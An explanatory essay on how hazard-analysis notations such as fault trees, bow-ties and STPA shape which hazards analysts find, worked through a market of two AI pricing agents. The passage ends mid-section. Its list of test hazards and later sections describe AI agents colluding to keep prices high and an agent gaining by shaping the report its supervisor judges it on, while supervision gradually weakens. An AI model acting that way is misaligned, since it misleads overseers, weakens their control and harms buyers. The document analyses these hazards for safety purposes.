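# How the choice of modelling notation shapes which AI hazards analysts find

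## What is a modelling notation, and what is an emergent hazard?

In hazard analysis, safety engineers look for ways a system could cause harm, ideally before anyone builds it. Engineers have analysed aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear power stations for decades, and researchers have recently begun to do the same for artificial intelligence (AI). Analysts cannot search a whole system directly, so they make a model of it, usually a diagram, and search the model. Each kind of diagram has symbols for only some things, so analysts can easily miss a cause of harm that they have no way to draw. This risk is greatest where several AI agents (programs that pursue a task, such as setting prices or writing code, with some independence) interact, because their combined behaviour may cause harm even when each agent does its own job properly.

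### Losses, hazards and accident models

A loss is an outcome that stakeholders want to prevent, such as injury, financial harm or loss of control over a system. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under unfavourable conditions. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates the difference with a nuclear power plant. Engineers cannot control the wind and probably cannot move the nearby city, but they can control whether radioactive material leaves the plant. The release is therefore the hazard, and any resulting deaths are the loss.

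It follows that a hazard can exist for a long time without any loss, and that "brake failure" is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself. The hazard might be that a vehicle comes too close to an obstacle. Leveson and Thomas warn beginners against confusing the two, because a team that starts from a list of broken parts will tend to overlook causes in which nothing breaks.

Any such analysis relies on an accident model, an assumption about how accidents happen. In the traditional model, an accident is a chain of failures. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and fragments hit someone. Engineers who use this model prevent accidents by making the events in the chain less likely or by putting barriers between them. The main rival in safety engineering is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which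 Nancy Leveson of MIT developed. In STAMP, an accident is a failure of control, meaning that the people and machines in charge of a process did not keep it within safe limits, whether or not any component broke.

The choice between such models affects what people look for. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, a review of eight accident investigation manuals, concluded that the causes found in an investigation reflect the assumptions of the accident model behind it. All eight manuals used what the review calls complex linear models. The reviewers read manuals rather than comparing finished investigations, so their evidence is stronger on which causes the manuals allow for than on which causes investigators find.

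### Notation and method

A notation is the set of symbols and rules an analyst uses to model a system or its failures. It determines what the analyst can write down. A method is a notation plus the steps and prompts for using it. People often use one name for both, so "fault tree" can refer to a diagram or to the procedure for producing it. The distinction matters when explaining why one team found a hazard that another missed.

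*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses an AI coding agent at work inside a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. Two of the paper's methods share a notation, the control structure, in which boxes represent controllers and the things they control, and arrows represent commands in one direction and feedback in the other. In the first method, STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), analysts read a description of how the system is meant to run and check whether each loop is complete and has somebody in charge of it. In the second, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), they look for circumstances in which each command would be dangerous.

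The two methods led the team to different kinds of findings. With STECA, they noticed that the public documents name someone who may expand the use of a new model but nobody who may cut it back. With STPA, they identified a scenario in which the command to shut down the agent comes only after the agent has done its damage. An analyst could draw either finding with the same boxes and arrows. The findings differed because the team asked different questions about the diagram.

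The case illustrates the distinction but does not measure it. The two models also differed in detail, with fifteen controllers in the STECA model and three in the STPA model, and Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts working from the same sources would plausibly have drawn different control structures. Any comparison between methods has this problem. If a team using one method finds more hazards than a team using another, the difference may come from the symbols, the prompts, the training or the people.

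### Five notations

In a fault tree, the analyst puts one unwanted event at the top and works down through AND and OR gates to basic events, such as a stuck valve. A cut set is a set of basic events that together are enough to cause the top event. A bow-tie diagram puts a single event at the centre, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The analyst marks barriers along the paths, which are measures meant to stop a cause from leading to the event or the event from leading to its consequences.

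An STPA control structure consists of controllers, controlled processes, control actions and feedback. Analysts search it for unsafe control actions, which are commands that create a hazard when they are not given, when they are given, or when their timing or duration is wrong.

A causal influence diagram is a graph of decisions, chance variables and utilities (the quantities that an agent tries to increase). An analyst can use the arrows between them to identify an agent's incentives, such as whether it would gain by changing something that its designers wanted it to leave alone. An agent-based model is a simulation in which many agents follow individual rules while the modeller observes the behaviour of the whole system. The modeller writes the rules in equations or code, so calling this kind of model a "notation" stretches the term slightly.

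Two older methods are common points of comparison. FMEA (Failure Mode and Effects Analysis) is a table of the ways each component can fail and the effects of each failure. In a HAZOP (Hazard and Operability study), a team applies guide words such as "no" or "more" to each part of a design.

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, sorts the engineering methods by accident model: fault trees and bow-ties are for failures, HAZOP is for deviations from normal operation, and STPA is for inadequate control. She is the leading advocate of STPA, but the sorting is fairly uncontroversial. Causal influence diagrams and agent-based models, which come from decision analysis and the social sciences, do not fit into it because neither comes with an assumption about how accidents happen.

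### Emergent hazards

An emergent hazard arises from interaction among parts, each of which may be working as designed. Leveson and Thomas give an example involving car ferries in Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Cars parked on a moving ferry do exactly that, so the device disabled the rental cars. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

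The 2014 explosion at the Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, had the same form but was far more serious. In Leveson's account, no safety device had failed before the reactor burst. An automatic protection system closed an outlet, as designed, to keep liquid from entering the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas. This also trapped gas in the reactor while an unforeseen chemical reaction was producing more, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices.

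The specification was faulty in both cases, though. The anti-theft device should have had an exception for ferries. Whether a hazard counts as "emergent" therefore depends partly on where the analyst draws the lines between parts, and with hindsight almost any interaction can be redescribed as a missing feature in one component. The term is still useful because, before the event, someone testing the device by itself against its specification would have had no reason to fail it.

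*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest catalogue of such hazards for systems of AI agents. It distinguishes three kinds of failure according to the agents' objectives and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal. To demonstrate it, Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on the traffic rules of different countries. One learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as the Indian training data prescribed. Although each model followed its own rules correctly, together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The experimenters deliberately chose conflicting rules, so the results show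 that such a failure is possible but don't measure how common it is.

Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but overlap. This broad definition covers any outcome where an available change would make some agent better off and none worse off. Overfishing is the classic example. In GovSim, a benchmark in which language models share a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

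Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. In the standard example, sellers keep prices high at buyers' expense. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Margins rose by 28% where two stations shared a local market and both had adopted the software, and by 9% across all markets with more than one station.

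<br>

These three kinds cover agents that pursue their goals competently. Hammond and colleagues treat harm through incompetence or vulnerability separately, under seven risk factors such as network effects and destabilising dynamics. They leave out anything that could arise in much the same way with a single AI system. They also explain that tests of one agent at a time are a poor guide because a system may work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm globally.

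### Two sellers and seven test hazards

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory at Berkeley went to Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen's *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how the prices of both new copies then climbed. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97, presumably because a person had noticed.

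Eisen guessed that profnath had the book and wanted to offer the lowest price by a small margin, while bordeebook did not have it, relied on its better ratings to attract a buyer, and added enough to cover the cost of buying a copy elsewhere. Each rule is sensible for a seller, but together they drove the price up because the two factors multiply to more than one and neither program had what Eisen calls a "sanity check". He reports no sale at these prices, so the hazard caused hardly any loss.

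Hammond and colleagues mention the book in a footnote to their discussion of collusion and refer back to it under feedback loops. The example fits better under feedback loops, because two sellers who ask 23 million dollars for a textbook don't sell it and so don't exploit anybody.

A modern version of this market makes a compact test for a notation. Two online sellers offer the same goods. At each firm an AI agent sets the prices, and both agents run on the same base model, a general-purpose language model that many companies adapt to their own uses. At each firm a human supervisor reads the agent's reports and can freeze prices. The losses to prevent are that buyers overpay, that a seller loses money or custom, and that a firm loses control of its own pricing. Seven test hazards threaten them:

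1. *Single error*: one agent misprices, for example by misplacing a decimal point.
2. *Shared error*: both agents misprice on the same input, such as an ambiguous notice from a supplier.
3. *Late correction*: the supervisor freezes prices, but only after the harm.
4. *Price spiral*: two harmless pricing rules multiply, as they did in 2011.
5. *Sustained high prices*: neither agent undercuts the other, although they have no agreement.
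6. *Influence on the supervisor*: an agent gains by shaping the report on which the supervisor judges it.
7. *Gradual loosening*: exceptions accumulate until supervision is weak.

By the strict definition, several of these are routes into a hazard rather than hazards. The only two hazardous states are that harmful prices are on display and that a supervisor can no longer restrain the agent. The single error is an ordinary component failure that any decent method should catch. The shared error is a borderline case, because both agents do fail and only the coincidence of their failures comes from the system. In the other five, every part, including the human, may be doing what its designers or employers asked.

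Of the test hazards, only sustained high prices fits clearly into one of the three kinds of multi-agent failure. It is collusion in the wide sense, which requires no message or intention, and it has the most direct experimental support. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports markets of language-model agents in which some set-ups led to prices near the monopoly level. Others settled at the competitive equilibrium, where neither seller can gain by changing its price alone. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), which bears on the shared base model, reports that pairs of similar agents that gave weight to future profits kept prices above the competitive level. Differences between the agents generally weakened the effect, but a difference in model size alone did not, because the smaller agent could follow the larger one's price. A plain instruction to avoid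 collusion brought prices down almost to cost. The hazard therefore depends on details of the set-up that a supervisor might not think to record.

A common base model can also contribute to the shared error. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few similar models and therefore to have flaws in common. Their example of late correction is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies found that trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. The programs acted faster than the people overseeing them could.

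The evidence for the last two hazards is thinner. Carlucci and colleagues describe close parallels at their imaginary AI company. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside its code tends to confirm what the agent says it meant to do, which gives the agent some influence over its own assessment even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Over months, permission exceptions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the amount of work to review grows while the number of reviewers does not. Each adjustment is reasonable at the time. The team derived these patterns from published documents and did not observe them in operation, so the mechanisms are plausible but have not been confirmed at a real company.

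## Does the way a problem is drawn change what people notice?

If a notation affects which hazards analysts find, people who study different drawings of the same system should notice different things. Psychologists and software engineers have tested this since the 1970s, mostly with small problems and often with students. Because they keep the problem fixed and change only how they present it, their results are easier to interpret than those from comparisons of whole methods, in which the procedure changes along with the diagram.

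### The car that would not start

The best-known of these experiments is Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978; 2012 reprint). The psychologists showed students a fault tree of reasons a car might not start. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start, and estimated how many of the delays came from each branch.

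One group of 93 students saw the whole tree, and two smaller groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", so students who noticed that a cause was missing should have counted it under "all other problems". Students with the full tree attributed 39.0% of failures to the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, and another 7.8% to other problems. A group whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have attributed about 46.8% to other problems, but it attributed only 14.0%.

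Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, set out the figures for all the groups, including professional car mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average:

| Who saw the pruned tree | Missing branches | People | Share "other" should have had | Share they gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 29 | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 26 | 61.1% | 22.7% |
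| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 16 | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Students whose tree left out the starting, ignition and mischief branches moved only about a sixth of the missing share into "other". They spread the rest over the remaining branches, so that the battery, for instance, went from 26% of all failures to 43%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which seems a little harsh. On the same pruned tree, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with the students' 16%, although the samples are so small that some of this difference may be chance. Even so, the mechanics failed to move most of the missing share into "other".

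The researchers also varied the amount of detail under each branch, which made little difference because people could judge the size of a branch from its name. When they presented one set of problems as two branches, such as "ignition system" and "distribution system", instead of one, people attributed about 30% more failures to that set. In a follow-up study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought the car was less likely to fail in the first place.

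The experiment shows that the groups were inconsistent with each other, but not which was closer to the truth, because the figures in the "should have had" column come from other participants, not from garage records. So a fuller tree doesn't necessarily give better estimates. Slovic and colleagues give an example in which more detail might mislead. An engineer explains every way radioactive waste could escape from a salt bed, to show how unlikely each one is, and the audience goes home more worried because it had never thought of so many.

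The experiment asked participants to estimate probabilities, not to find hazards, so it bears only indirectly on hazard analysis. A student who gave "other" 14% may still have known that starter motors fail. But a team that believes its diagram covers 86% of failures has less reason to keep looking than one that believes it covers about half.

### Why people overlook the missing branches

Slovic and colleagues explain the result by availability, the tendency to judge something common if examples of it come easily to mind. A branch prompts people to think of examples only if it is drawn on the page.

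There are at least two less worrying explanations. The categories might be ambiguous, so that someone who seems to have forgotten a faulty starter has filed it under "battery". Or participants might give a low figure for "other" because they reasonably assume that whoever drew the tree knew about cars and included the main causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested both explanations along with availability. They varied the credibility of the cover story, watched people generate causes to isolate availability, and had people sort causes into categories to measure ambiguity. Credibility explained none of the effect, while availability was a broad problem that ambiguity made worse where the tree's designer could not remove it.

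Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed a different mechanism, in which people start by giving every category on the list an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little. Each category starts at about 14% if there are seven and at 25% if there are four. This accounts for the effect of splitting a branch, since two categories start with twice the share of one. They found the bias even among top experts in decision analysis, though knowledge of the subject reduced it.

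However, a preference for equal shares can't fully explain the car results. If the students with four boxes believed that 46.8% of failures belonged under "other" and leaned towards an equal share of 25%, their answer should have fallen between the two. They gave 14.0%, which is below both. The same is true of the other two groups in the table. So people probably did fail to think of some of the missing causes, as the availability explanation implies.

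If so, the obvious remedy is to have people think of more causes before they estimate. Dubé-Rioux and Russo reported in 1988 that managers underestimated "other" much as the students had, and that generating further causes reduced the error. But Ofir (2000), in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who had to generate only a few reasons for a failure gave "other" a higher share than people who had to generate many. The longer list was harder to produce, and participants apparently took the difficulty as a sign that other problems were rare.

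In two further experiments, Ofir found that this depended on expertise. People who knew little about the subject judged by how easily causes came to mind, while people who knew more judged by the causes they had actually recalled. A brainstorming session before the analysis may therefore help an experienced team but mislead a team of beginners. The more knowledgeable participants were also more accurate, but even they failed to adjust fully for the missing branches.

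### Counting what people find

Software engineers have run experiments that come closer to hazard analysis. They give participants a description of a system in one of several forms and count the hazards or threats the participants list.

In *An Empirical Evaluation about Using Models to Improve Preliminary Safety Analysis*, Vilela (2020) asked 12 computer engineering students to analyse one function of a train control system, in which an operator enters or changes a train's schedule. Six read it as a textual use case, a numbered list of the steps that a user and a system take. The other six saw it in BPMN (Business Process Modeling Notation), a kind of flow chart with a lane for each actor. Everyone had the same training and a diagram of the whole system.

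On average, the BPMN group listed 69% more hazards and 51% more causes of hazards than the text group. These differences are large, but with six people in each group, neither was statistically significant. Even one-sided tests of whether BPMN did better gave p-values of 0.19 for hazards and 0.21 for causes. One very productive student could have changed the averages a lot, and the student who found the most hazards was in the text group.

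Which group did better also depended on what Vilela counted. The text group reported more accidents in total, but some of them, such as leaking fuel and collisions with wild animals, were unrelated to scheduling. After Vilela excluded those, the BPMN group had 15 reports and the text group had 14. The exclusion was reasonable in an experiment about one function, but in a real analysis a hazard outside the expected scope may be the one the team most needs to know about.

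The groups differed in the kinds of accident they listed as well as in the number. Four of the six BPMN students listed derailment, compared with two in the text group, and only BPMN students mentioned delays. Only the text group mentioned stolen data and a train hitting a maintenance crew, each from one student. The written use case mentions maintenance as a possible conflict with the schedule, so the student who thought of the crew may have got the idea there, but it is impossible to tell from one student.

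Vilela took the train example from Stålhane and Sindre's *An Experimental Comparison of System Diagrams and Textual Use Cases* (2014), whose results were more favourable to text. Non-experts were better at finding hazards in peripheral equipment with system diagrams, but text was as good or better for every other kind of hazard. Stålhane and Sindre had already reported in 2008 that people found more hazards with textual misuse cases (use cases that describe how things could go wrong or how someone could do harm) than with diagrams. In 2010, with Lydie du Bousquet, they compared textual use cases with sequence diagrams, which show the messages that pass between the parts of a system. Text was better for finding hazards in the system's operation, such as user mistakes, while sequence diagrams were better for finding hazards inside the system.

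The results make more sense if people tend to find hazards in whatever the representation shows them, whether that is equipment, messages or the steps a user takes. Stålhane and Sindre similarly suggest that how information is brought into focus might lead an analyst to notice some hazards and ignore others. It would be hard to conclude from these results whether text or diagrams are better in general.

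Studies in computer security have found a more consistent difference. An attack tree resembles a fault tree, but the event at the top is an attacker's goal and the branches are ways to achieve it. Opdahl and Sindre (2009) compared attack trees with misuse cases in experiments with students. Karpati, Redda and colleagues then gave the tasks to practitioners in their workplace, in *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (2014). Both the students and the practitioners tended to identify more threats with attack trees, so this result is better supported than those based only on students.

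Misuse cases had their own advantage, because they led the practitioners towards threats from earlier stages of development. Simply counting threats would have hidden this, since ten variations on one attack add more to the total than one threat of a kind nobody else had considered. Karpati and colleagues recommend that developers use both techniques.

Not every change of notation has a visible effect. *A controlled experiment on component fault trees* (Jung, Jedlitschka and colleagues, 2013) compared ordinary fault trees with a version divided into modules that match the system's components. Eighteen participants from industry and academia used both on avionics tasks. The numbers of correct and incorrect solutions did not differ significantly, although participants rated the component version higher for consistency, clarity and ease of maintenance. An experiment with 18 people could easily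 miss a modest effect, and the task was to model failures correctly rather than to discover new ones. Still, the result is roughly what we would expect if a notation matters mainly through which failures it helps analysts notice, since the two versions differ more in how they arrange failures than in which failures they can express.

The participants' enthusiasm for component fault trees also suggests that people may prefer a notation that doesn't improve their answers. Labunets (2016), in *Security Risk Assessment Methods*, reports a similar pattern across a series of security analysis studies. Visual models could make a method seem easier to use, but also less useful when the diagrams grew too large to follow. A catalogue of known threats and countermeasures, by contrast, could change how well a method actually worked.

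### Three ways to miss a hazard

Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel called their 2009 review of accident investigation manuals "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find" because findings tend to fit the investigator's accident model. For example, an investigator might look for a broken part in the case of the 23-million-dollar book. After finding none, the investigator might blame the person who failed to check the prices and record the case as human error.

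One reason analysts may miss a hazard in a diagram is that the notation has no symbol for its cause. If every event in a fault tree has to be a failure, for example, there is no obvious place for two pricing rules that both work correctly but compound each other's effects into a price spiral. The analyst has to leave the spiral out, write it in the margin or use another notation.

Sometimes the notation has a suitable symbol but nothing prompts the analyst to use it. In a control structure, the arrow for "freeze prices" looks the same whether the supervisor's command arrives in time or an hour too late. An analyst can use that arrow to describe a late correction, but probably won't think of one unless asked about timing. A checklist or a better set of questions would fix this without changing the diagram.

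A partial diagram can also look complete. A team might draw one branch for each seller's errors, one for the supplier's ambiguous notice and one for a careless supervisor. This would look like a thorough analysis of the market, and the team might stop before considering that the agents could keep prices high without any error.

The experiments offer little evidence on whether a missing symbol leads analysts to overlook a cause. The pruned trees always had a box for other problems, and Vilela's students wrote their hazards in a table, where they could put anything. Anyone can check whether a notation has a symbol for a given cause by reading its rules. It is harder to know how often a missing symbol leads a competent team to overlook the cause, because people can and do write in the margins.

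The evidence for missing prompts is better. Availability depends largely on prompts. The words "ignition system" remind people of ignition faults, while "all other problems" reminds them of nothing in particular. Labunets's threat catalogues are also prompts, and they could affect results even if the symbols stayed the same.

An experiment with bow-tie diagrams by Meland, Bernsmed and colleagues shows that analysts can neglect a type of barrier even when the diagram has a place for it. The students found most of the threats and consequences that experts had found, and some new ones. But they concentrated on preventive barriers, on the left of the diagram, while experienced professionals balanced these with reactive barriers, on the right. Both groups had the same symbols, so the difference must have come from what the professionals already knew to ask.

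The argument for false completeness is plausible, and some indirect evidence supports it. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, argues that experts are fairly good at spotting a mistake on the page, because it looks wrong, but that an omission gives them no such cue. Experts probably judge whether a fault tree is complete by comparing it with complete trees they have seen for similar problems. Strigini reviews the psychological literature and reports no new data, and his example of a hard-to-find omission comes from Slovic and colleagues, so this isn't independent support. If he is right, analysts of interacting AI agents are poorly placed to notice omissions, because they have seen few finished analyses of such systems and have little idea what a complete one looks like.

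The 1978 experiment doesn't show whether people underestimated the missing causes because the tree looked complete or because nothing reminded them of those causes. When the researchers removed a branch, they took away the words that would have served as reminders and left no visible gap. They told participants that the list was incomplete, but not by how much. A new version of the experiment could leave three blank branches on the tree, so that participants would see the size of the gap without learning what belonged in it. If their estimates for the missing causes then rose to the level of the full tree, the low estimates in the original experiment would be mostly due to the tree's complete appearance. If the estimates stayed low, the cause would be the missing words.

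## What do fault trees and bow-ties show and hide?

Fault trees and bow-ties both start from one unwanted event. The analyst chooses the event and works out what could cause it, so a hazard unconnected to that event won't appear on the diagram, however careful the analyst is.

### Building a fault tree

*Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) dates the technique to 1961, when engineers used it to look for possible faults in a missile launch control system. In 1981 the US nuclear regulator issued a handbook that became the leading guide to drawing fault trees. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) updated it for NASA.

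In the market with two sellers, suppose the unwanted event is that both charge a harmful price. A buyer who finds one seller too expensive can go to the other, so each seller is in effect a backup for the other. Buyers are stuck only if both prices are harmful.

The analyst first has to decide what "harmful" means. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that a surprising number of analysts define the top event wrongly and so analyse the wrong problem. They recommend writing down exact criteria, including when the event counts as having happened. For the market, the top event could be both sellers displaying a price more than double their average for the previous month.

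The analyst then looks only for the immediate causes of the top event, which Stamatelatos and colleagues call "thinking small". For example, if no water comes out of a tap, either the tap is blocked or no water is reaching it. Someone who starts by suspecting the water company may never consider a blocked pipe inside the house.

The immediate cause of the top event in the market is that sellers A and B both display a harmful price, so the analyst joins these two events with an AND gate. One level down, each seller displays a harmful price because its agent has made an error. If the analyst stops there, the two errors are the basic events and together form the tree's only cut set. This cut set is minimal because neither error alone would cause the top event.

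Suppose each agent has a 0.01 probability of making such an error on any given day. If the errors are independent, the probability that both agents err on the same day is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one day in 10,000.

### Errors with a shared cause

The two agents run on the same base model, though, so they may misread the same supplier's notice in the same way. The analyst can add this shared error to the tree by placing it under both sellers:

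```
Both sellers display a harmful price
  AND
  ├── Seller A displays a harmful price
  │     OR
  │     ├── a: agent A errs on its own
  │     └── s: both agents misread the same notice
  └── Seller B displays a harmful price
        OR
        ├── b: agent B errs on its own
        └── s: both agents misread the same notice
```

To find the cut sets, the analyst starts at the top and replaces each gate with its inputs, a procedure that Jahanian works through for a larger tree. An AND gate puts its inputs in the same set, while an OR gate creates a separate set for each input. This tree gives the sets {a, b}, {a, s}, {s, b} and {s}. The shared error s is enough by itself, so {a, s} and {s, b} are redundant. The minimal cut sets are {a, b} and {s}.

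The tree now contains a single event that can defeat both sellers at once, and the numbers change accordingly. In the beta-factor model, the most common way to calculate the effect, beta is the fraction of a component's failures whose cause also affects the others. If beta is one tenth, each agent's error probability of 0.01 divides into 0.001 for shared errors and 0.009 for errors of its own. The probability of the top event is then 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081, about eleven times the earlier figure. (Adding the two terms counts days with both kinds of error twice, but such days are too rare to matter.)

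Almost all of the new figure comes from the shared error, so the result depends heavily on beta. If half of all errors are shared, the probability is 0.005 + 0.005² = 0.005025, about fifty times the original. Analysts can estimate beta for pumps and valves from maintenance records, but for two pricing agents on one base model they would mostly be guessing. Hammond and colleagues expect agents built on similar models to have flaws in common, which suggests that the guess shouldn't be low.

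Wrongly assuming that components fail independently causes a larger error when there are more backups. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of three components that each fail with probability one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. If 1% of failures have a common cause, the chance is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times higher. They describe calculated probabilities of one in a billion or less as "fictitious", because such a figure generally means the analyst has left out more likely routes to the top event.

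An analyst who omits the shared error can't tell from the result, since 0.0001 looks plausible. Stamatelatos and colleagues suggest looking for cut sets whose events are all of the same kind, such as the failure of several identical valves, and adding a common cause to each. {A errs, B errs} is such a set. But this only works if the analyst knows that the components are alike, and an analyst at one firm may not know which base model its competitor uses.

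### From a fault tree to a bow-tie

To turn a fault tree into a bow-tie, the analyst keeps the unwanted event and its causes and adds the consequences.

The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA, 2020) describes how to build a bow-tie in eight steps. The analyst defines the scenario and the central event, then lists the threats that could directly cause the event and the consequences that could directly follow. Next, the analyst adds controls that prevent the event, controls that help people recover from it, and "escalation factors", meaning anything that could weaken a control. Finally, the analyst uses the diagram to judge how well each control works. Chemical engineers usually call the controls barriers and the escalation factors degradation factors. The CAA calls the whole scenario the "hazard", but a hazard in the sense of a dangerous system state is closer to the central event.

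In the market, the central event can again be both sellers displaying a harmful price. The threats on the left include separate errors by the two agents and a supplier's notice that both misread. Suppose each firm has two preventive barriers: a limit on how far a price can rise in a day and a second AI program that checks each price before the firm publishes it. The consequences on the right are that buyers overpay and the sellers lose business. Recovery barriers include the supervisors' power to freeze prices and a policy of refunding customers. Degradation factors might include a supervisor having too many reports to read, or somebody raising the daily limit for a sale and forgetting to lower it.

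Unlike the fault tree, the bow-tie therefore shows what happens after harmful prices appear. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Bow-Tie Diagram* lists among the method's advantages that non-specialists can understand it and that the left side clearly shows "the full range of initiating events". But the diagram can only show events the analyst thought of. Its readers are in much the same position as the students who saw a pruned fault tree, except that a bow-tie usually doesn't even have a branch for "all other problems".

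### When two barriers depend on the same thing

A row of barriers in a bow-tie looks reassuring, and the safety organisations that promote bow-ties have strict rules about what counts as a barrier. CCPS, the process safety centre of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, requires every barrier to be effective, independent and auditable. An active barrier, which responds to a problem, must also be able to detect it, decide what to do and act. *More Effective Bow Ties and Better Siting and Layout of Facilities* summarises *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a book that CCPS publishes jointly with the Energy Institute, as requiring that each barrier be able to stop the threat completely and be independent of the threat and of the other barriers on the same path.

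*Bow Tie Methodology*, guidance from Australia's military aviation regulator, DASA, gives an example of a barrier that breaks the rule. A system that runs on engine power does not protect against engine failure.

The checking program in the market may have the same defect. If it runs on the same base model as the pricing agents, it might catch every misplaced decimal point but misread the supplier's notice exactly as they did. It would then give no protection against the misreading, yet the diagram shows it the same way on both paths.

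Dependence between two barriers is harder to notice. Suppose the checking program and the supervisor each miss one harmful price in ten. If their misses are independent, one harmful price in 100 gets past both. But if the supervisor relies on a summary that the checking program writes, and half of each barrier's misses have a shared cause, the same beta-factor calculation gives 0.05 + 0.05² = 0.0525, or about one in 19. The second barrier is then much less effective than the diagram suggests. The barriers would also be dependent if one overworked person had to approve unusual prices in the morning and freeze bad ones in the afternoon.

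A standard bow-tie has no line connecting one barrier to another. The analyst can write "same base model" as a degradation factor under each barrier, but readers then have to notice the repetition. DASA also advises analysts to use such factors sparingly and avoid repetition, which keeps the diagram readable but could remove this clue. The problem also occurs in oil and gas, where JPT's *Advanced Process Safety Barrier Management* mentions human factors and organisational deficiencies as common causes of barrier failure. A fault tree handles shared causes better because the analyst can enter the same cause in several places under one name, and it will then appear in the cut sets.

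### The seven test hazards

The table sets out where each test hazard could go in the two diagrams, assuming an analyst who already knows about it.

| Test hazard | Fault tree | Bow-tie |
|---|---|---|
| Single error | A basic event, but not a cut set if the top event involves both sellers | A threat, if the central event involves only one seller |
| Shared error | A cut set with one event, if the analyst adds it | A threat, and a degradation factor for any barrier on the same base model |
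| Late correction | A basic event, if its wording includes a time limit | A recovery barrier that is not effective |
| Price spiral | A loop, which the analyst must cut or replace with a fixed condition | A threat, with the daily limit as its barrier |
| Sustained high prices | Two basic events, with no reason for either | A threat, with no reason for it |
| Influence on the supervisor | A basic event ("the report is misleading"), without the agent's incentive | A recovery barrier that is not independent of the threat |
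| Gradual loosening | A difference between trees from different dates | A degradation factor, with no date |

Although the single error is the simplest of the seven, it falls outside the tree as drawn because one seller's mistake doesn't cause the top event. The analyst needs another tree for the event that at least one seller displays a harmful price. In that tree, an OR gate replaces the AND gate, each error becomes its own cut set, and the probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0199 if the errors are independent. Stamatelatos and colleagues make the same point with a two-valve pipe, in which any one of three faults can stop the flow but an unwanted flow needs three faults together.

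The choice of top event matters even more for sustained high prices. The definition used so far compares each price with the previous month's average. If both agents have kept prices high for months, that average is also high, so the top event does not occur. The analyst would have to compare prices with costs instead, but would have reason to do so only if they already suspected that prices could stay high without any error.

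The bow-tie is fairly good at revealing the agent's influence over the supervisor. The supervisor must detect a problem before freezing a price, and does so by reading the agent's own report. Under the CCPS rules, the freeze is therefore not an independent barrier against that agent, for the same reason that an engine-driven system cannot protect against engine failure. A team that applied the rules strictly would find this dependence without considering the agent's goals. However, the team would not learn that the agent might gain by shaping the report, so it might treat the problem as an occasional inaccuracy.

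### Loops, incentives and slow change

The price spiral seems at first to fit into a fault tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues sort component faults into three categories. A component has a primary fault if it breaks under conditions it should have withstood, a secondary fault if it breaks under conditions outside its design, and a command fault if it works properly but at the wrong time or in the wrong place, usually because of a wrong signal from elsewhere. Bordeebook's program had a command fault, since it correctly multiplied a price that was already absurd.

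So the analyst writes "seller B's price is harmful because seller A's is" and looks for the cause of seller A's price, which is seller B's price. A fault tree can't contain this loop, because Ruijters and Stoelinga (2014), in *Fault Tree Analysis*, define it as a directed acyclic graph, a network of arrows in which no path leads back to its start. In their handbook, Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend cutting the loop. When the analyst traces a bad signal back to the system that sent it, they include only that system's internal failures in the tree. Neither program in the price spiral has an internal failure, so the analyst has nothing to add after the cut.

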